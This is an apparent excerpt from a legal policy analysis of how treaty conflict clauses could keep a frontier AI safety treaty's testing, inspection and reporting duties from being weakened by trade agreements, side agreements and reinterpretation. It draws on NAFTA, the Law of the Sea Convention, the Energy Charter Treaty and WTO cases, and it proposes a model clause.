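- **Implementing declaration:** a party announces that it will carry out a treaty through lighter measures, as Ukraine did for private companies when it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.
- **Pressure on draft law:** officials weaken a bill because they fear it would breach another agreement, as European trade officials did with the AI Act.
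- **Later interpretation:** the words stay the same, but the parties agree to read them less strictly.

| Route | Clause that helps most | What the clause cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No lowering of protection | Governments dropping a promise that never bound them |
| Side agreement | Limits on side agreements, with advance notice | A weaker treaty that all the parties join |
| Implementing declaration | A ban on declarations that change a duty's legal effect | A choice that the treaty itself allows |
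| Pressure on draft law | Priority over trade agreements | Overcautious legal advice |
| Later interpretation | The more protective rule applies | A looser reading that every party accepts |

### Priority over other treaties

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which bound Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 to 2020, stated that it took priority over their other agreements, except for certain environmental treaties. Under Article 104, the "specific trade obligations" in treaties on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste "shall prevail to the extent of the inconsistency" (International Trade Administration, 2023). An annex added two border agreements, and the three governments could add others in writing.

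To use the exception, a government that could comply with an environmental treaty in several equally effective and reasonably available ways had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

This protection proved narrow after Canada stopped exports of toxic PCB waste in 1995. S.D. Myers, an Ohio company that wanted to treat the waste, claimed compensation under NAFTA, and Canada cited the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in its defense. The arbitrators found in 2000 that the convention did not yet have priority over NAFTA because the United States had never ratified it. Even if it had, Canada would have had to comply with it in the way least inconsistent with NAFTA. Canada lost and had to pay about six million Canadian dollars.

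A frontier AI treaty on such a list would therefore protect only what it clearly required. If it merely encouraged governments to inspect models, a trade tribunal could ignore the priority clause. But Article 104 had the advantage of being part of the trade agreement itself, so a trade tribunal had to apply it.

### Limits on side agreements

Article 311 of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea restricts side agreements more than the Vienna Convention's general rule does. As the United Nations' *Final Provisions* shows, a side agreement must also leave intact "the basic principles embodied herein". States planning one must notify the other parties, through the depositary, of their plan and of the changes they intend to make.

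The convention gives extra protection to the principle that the deep seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind. The parties agreed never to amend that principle or join any agreement that departs from it. The convention also forbids most reservations. A party may make a declaration when it joins, but the declaration may not "exclude or modify" the legal effect of a provision for that party. Similar wording would be useful in an AI safety treaty to prevent parties from using declarations to dilute their commitments.

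The protection was weaker in practice than the wording suggests. In 1994, shortly before the Law of the Sea Convention entered into force, governments adopted an "implementation" agreement that removed limits on seabed mining and the duty to transfer mining technology to developing countries. The agreement reaffirmed the common heritage principle but cut much of what developing countries had expected from it. A drafter who wants to protect outside testing of AI models should protect the testing duty itself, because a treaty could keep a principle such as "safe development" after that duty is removed.

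### The more protective rule applies

The ruling in Vattenfall's nuclear case was based on Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which preserves the treaty's protections against both earlier and later agreements "where any such provision is more favourable to the Investor or Investment". Investors have since used the clause outside Europe.

In January 2026, Singapore's International Commercial Court upheld a £183 million arbitration award against Poland under the Energy Charter Treaty (Raneda, 2026, *Singapore Court Upholds Intra-EU ECT Arbitration Award, Dismisses Objections Based On Komstroy*). Two British companies had started the case in 2020, while EU law still applied in Britain, and Poland argued that EU law ruled out the arbitration. In *DNZ v DOA and another* (2026), judges Maniam, Hascher and Ramsey accepted that arbitration gave investors an additional and therefore more favourable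 protection. They also refused to treat two declarations by EU governments as an agreed interpretation of the treaty. The treaty's other parties had not accepted the declarations, and Hungary had objected to them. Courts inside the EU have ruled the other way.

The EU countries' side agreement on the Energy Charter Treaty entered into force on 25 June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). Every member state except Hungary has signed it. *The Komstroy Declarations and the Inter Se Treaty on intra-EU Investment Arbitration* doubts that the agreement will have its intended effect. Investors will probably cite Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty against it.

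Article 16 has held up against 26 governments largely because private companies can enforce it, and a company with £183 million at stake will pay for years of litigation. Nobody has a comparable financial reason to enforce a duty to test AI models, so a safety treaty might have to let a public body, such as an international safety institute, bring cases.

Human rights treaties use a similar rule. Under Article 53 of the *European Convention on Human Rights*, as reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, nothing in the convention may limit rights that people have under national law or other treaties. Articles 21 and 22 of the AI convention follow the same approach.

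The rule works badly when two rights conflict. Ireland relied on it in 1992 to defend a ban on telling pregnant women about abortion clinics abroad, arguing that Irish law gave the unborn more protection than the convention did. The European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated freedom of expression. It avoided ranking the two rights by observing that women could get the information elsewhere. *Article 53 and Minimum Protection by the European Court of Human Rights* (2022) finds that the court typically avoids or balances conflicts between rights rather than applying Article 53.

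AI safety duties can also conflict. Giving inspectors a copy of a model's weights helps them find hidden dangers, but it creates another copy that could be stolen.

### No lowering of protection

A non-regression clause forbids a party from reducing the protection its own law provides. For example, under Article 391 of the EU–UK trade agreement, a party "shall not weaken or reduce" its levels of environmental and climate protection below those at the end of 2020 "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". Failing to enforce the law counts as weakening protection.

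Targets already in law count towards the protected standard even if their deadlines come later. This would matter for AI because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they applied, and a clause that protected only rules already in operation would not have covered that delay.

The words about trade make such clauses harder to enforce. In 2017, the United States lost a case against Guatemala over a similar phrase in a labour clause. It proved that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting workers at eight workplaces, but not that enough of these failures had affected trade. A government that stopped testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons could likewise argue that it had endangered people without giving its companies a trade advantage.

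If a panel of experts finds a breach of Article 391 and the breach continues, the other side may eventually suspend some of its own trade obligations. The agreement also allows "rebalancing" measures, probably tariffs, where large differences in protection materially affect trade. These measures can apply even if neither side has lowered its standards, because one side may have raised its own. These provisions do not cover AI safety.

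The 2018 Escazú Agreement, on environmental rights in Latin America and the Caribbean, lists non-regression among its guiding principles and does not tie it to trade. It also preserves more favourable rights under other agreements, including future ones. This wording suits a safety treaty better, but Escazú's compliance committee is expressly non-judicial and cannot punish anyone.

### Clauses that avoid the choice

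Some clauses require governments to respect other institutions without establishing whose rules prevail. The UN agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, in force since January 2026, requires parties to apply it "in a manner that does not undermine" existing legal instruments and bodies, such as fisheries organisations. The agreement does not define "undermine", so a fisheries body could object that a new marine reserve undermines its authority, while a conservationist could answer that the reserve only helps the body do its job.

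The clause protects existing bodies whether their standards are strict or lax. In an AI treaty, it could protect the network of safety institutes, but also an organisation that had published a lenient testing standard. Drafters would do better to protect named duties than whichever institutions existed first.

Other texts contradict themselves, usually because the negotiators could not agree. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, states in its preamble that it does not change the parties' rights and obligations under existing agreements. The next paragraph adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". Exporters of modified crops could rely on the first statement and importing countries on the second.

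UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity does the same in its binding text. Article 20 requires parties to take the convention into account when they apply other treaties, "without subordinating" it to them, but also rules out any reading of the convention that modifies rights and obligations under those treaties. A government can therefore argue for a reading of a trade agreement that fits the convention, but the trade rule prevails if it is too clear to be read that way.

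### What tribunals have done with overlapping treaties

In *EC – Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The European side cited the Cartagena Protocol, but the WTO panel decided that it did not have to take the protocol into account. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to consider "relevant rules", which the panel read as rules binding every party to the treaty being interpreted, in this case every WTO member. Because the protocol did not bind all of them, its contradictory preamble did not affect the decision.

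Koskenniemi disagreed with the panel in his study for the International Law Commission, according to a blog post from the time, *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link*. He argued that another treaty can be relevant even if it does not bind every WTO member. This reading is more sensible because few treaties will ever have all the same members as the WTO. But drafters should still write protection for AI safety measures into the trade agreements themselves, in case a panel takes the narrower view.

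*Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015) shows that even a trade agreement's priority clause may fail in a dispute under another agreement. Peru charged import duties that rose when world food prices fell. It had signed a free trade agreement with Guatemala, not yet in force, that let it keep this system and included a clause meant to give the agreement priority over WTO law. Guatemala complained to the WTO anyway and won. The Appellate Body held that to change their obligations to one another, WTO members must use the WTO's own procedures, such as waivers and the exception for free trade areas. A priority clause in an AI treaty would face the same problem in a WTO dispute.

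A weak dispute clause in one treaty can also block compulsory arbitration under another. Australia and New Zealand sued Japan in 1999 over its experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The Law of the Sea Convention provides for compulsory arbitration, but the three countries also had a 1993 tuna treaty under which a case could go to court only with everyone's consent. In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2000), the arbitrators decided that the tuna treaty excluded the compulsory procedure, so they could not hear the case. In 2015, the tribunal in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea required a clearer exclusion. An AI treaty should state that no procedure in another agreement excludes its own.

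Ireland had the opposite problem of too many courts. In 2001 it tried to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant at Sellafield, which would make nuclear fuel containing plutonium. It brought one arbitration under a treaty on pollution of the north-east Atlantic and another under the Law of the Sea Convention. The second tribunal suspended its work because EU law might give the EU's own court sole authority over the dispute. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by bringing the Law of the Sea case, and Ireland dropped it. After more than five years, no tribunal had decided whether the plant endangered the Irish Sea.

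Drafters of an AI treaty can choose a single forum for disputes, but they cannot override the EU court's claim to hear disputes between EU member states. They would have to provide for those disputes separately, preferably with a deadline, because a dangerous model could spread long before judges decided who should hear the case.

### Thresholds, notice and inspections

A treaty needs technical limits that governments can update without renegotiating the whole treaty. It could put the duty to test and a permanent minimum standard in the main text, and the detailed thresholds in an annex. A large majority could tighten the thresholds, but loosening them would require consensus.

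Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the parties can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already controls, provided the majority includes most developing and most developed countries. The decision then binds all parties without further ratification. By contrast, an amendment proposed under the Law of the Sea Convention's simplified procedure fails if a single party objects within twelve months.

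An AI treaty must define "tighten" carefully. Lowering a threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> training operations makes the standard stricter because it brings more models under the rules. Leaving the threshold unchanged can weaken the standard, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The minimum standard should therefore also cover any model with specified dangerous abilities, however little computation its training took.

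Advance notice of side agreements gives the other parties a chance to object before anyone has signed. The Law of the Sea Convention requires notice but does not say how far in advance. In the Singapore case, the investors complained that EU governments had never notified the Energy Charter's other members of a plan to modify the arbitration clause. A safety treaty could require governments to send the full text to all parties ninety days before signing. This duty would be reciprocal, unlike the consultation duties in American trade agreements.

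Most source-code clauses in trade agreements also need a better exception for safety inspections. The Blavatnik School of Government recommends removing those clauses or revising them to protect trade secrets without blocking oversight of AI. A revised clause could let regulators require access to "source code, model weights or interfaces to assess a model's safety, before or after release", if they keep the information confidential. It should avoid the word "specific", so that routine checks clearly qualify.

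The EU–UK agreement gives environmental treaties weaker protection. It restates that measures implementing them "may be justified" under the general exceptions, so a government must still prove that its measure qualifies.

### A model clause

The International Law Commission advises drafters to aim conflict clauses at particular provisions and, where appropriate, link them to a means of settling disputes. Suppose a frontier AI treaty requires outside testing before release (Article 4), access for inspectors (Article 5) and accident reports (Article 6). Its clause on other agreements could read:

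1. Between the parties, Articles 4 to 6 prevail over any earlier or later agreement to the extent that it gives less protection against the dangers listed in Annex A.
2. The parties shall compare agreements duty by duty, not as a whole.
3. No party may release another from a duty in Articles 4 to 6. A party planning an agreement that affects these duties shall send the text to all other parties ninety days before signing.
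4. Any trade agreement between parties shall contain an exception for measures that Articles 4 to 6 require.
5. A two-thirds majority may tighten the thresholds in Annex B. Only a consensus may loosen them.
6. Any party may bring a dispute about this article to the treaty's tribunal. No procedure in another agreement excludes this right.

### A trade agreement that also claims priority

Japan, Canada and Australia join this treaty in 2030. Four years later, Japan and Canada conclude a digital trade agreement that forbids demands for model weights, with no exception for safety inspections. The agreement also states that it prevails over all their other agreements.

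Between Japan and Canada, the two priority clauses cancel each other out. The later-in-time rule favours the trade agreement, but the special-law rule probably favours the inspections. The outcome would depend heavily on which tribunal heard the case. A trade panel would start from the trade agreement, and if it followed the reasoning in *Peru – Agricultural Products*, it might give no effect to the safety treaty's clause.

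Australia is in a much better position because it has not given up its right to have AI models inspected in Japan and Canada, and paragraph 6 lets it sue. Paragraph 3 prohibits the release, so Article 41 of the Vienna Convention does not permit it either. The model clause cannot void the trade agreement, but it makes Japan and Canada answerable to Australia if they stop inspecting.

Paragraph 4 may do more good than paragraph 1 because it applies while officials are still writing the trade agreement. A Canadian negotiator could cite a binding duty to include the exception, and Australia would have ninety days to notice if it were missing.

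If Australia also joined the trade agreement, no party to the earlier treaty would be left to object. All the parties to a treaty can agree to undo it, whatever they promised one another earlier, so the clause would only have required them to do so openly.

### A later treaty that is both stricter and looser

In 2036 the same three countries join a second safety treaty. The first treaty required outside testing of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The second lowers the threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> but lets developers run the tests themselves. It has no clause about the first treaty.

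Neither treaty is more protective as a whole. Without the model clause, the later-in-time rule might replace outside tests with developer tests for the largest models. Paragraph 2 makes it clearer that models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations still need outside tests, and that those between the two thresholds need at least developer tests.

Japan might fairly object that it accepted the lower threshold only because companies could do their own testing, and that nobody agreed to the combination. But the governments could have avoided the problem by stating in 2036 that the new treaty replaced the old one. It seems reasonable to make the side that wants less protection ask for it explicitly.

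Comparing duties one by one fails when they protect against different dangers. Suppose the 2036 treaty also required developers to keep weights in sealed facilities that no outsider may enter. That rule would be stricter about theft, but it would prevent the 2030 treaty's inspectors from doing their work. A tribunal would have to balance the two, as the human rights court does, or the parties could admit a few inspectors under guard.

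### Where wording is not enough

Governments had never accepted a duty to repeat risk thresholds in the summit declarations, so no clause could have kept them there. A binding treaty is harder to abandon, but most treaties let their parties leave. The Law of the Sea Convention has protections against side agreements, but it still allows a party to withdraw on one year's notice. A safety treaty could keep its duties binding for some years after a party withdraws, as the Energy Charter Treaty does for investments, though a government determined to leave might ignore those duties too.

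Powerful states are more likely to refuse paragraph 6 than any other provision. Without it, Australia could still protest, publish evidence and perhaps suspend its own obligations, but stopping its own inspections would hardly make anyone safer. The clause would also do little against a tariff threat, which can make a government break a safety duty even when nobody disputes that the duty has legal priority.

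### Whether strict clauses keep states out

The history of the Law of the Sea Convention supports the objection that rigid treaties deter states from joining. Nearly all the countries that ratified it before 1994 were developing countries. Germany, Japan and Britain joined after the implementation agreement rewrote the mining rules, and the United States has still not joined. But these four governments had objected mainly to what the mining rules required of them, and much less to Article 311. Countries that dislike outside testing of AI will probably stay away from a treaty that requires it, however flexible its other clauses are.

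Locking in outdated rules is more dangerous for AI than for the law of the sea. Boyle (2005), in *Further Development of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, describes how states have developed that convention through additional agreements and non-binding texts, without needing to amend it formally. Governments might not have time for this if a new training method made their thresholds useless within months. A ban on lowering protection could also preserve a test that experts had found worthless, or discourage a government from trying a strict rule because it might never be able to repeal it.

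The EU–UK agreement partly addresses this problem by measuring the environmental protection that a party's law provides "overall", so a government can replace one rule with another that works as well. But a ministry could describe almost any weakening of its rules as an equivalent reform. For AI, a safer version would let governments change their testing methods but require them to show independent evaluators that the new tests find at least as many dangerous models as the old ones.
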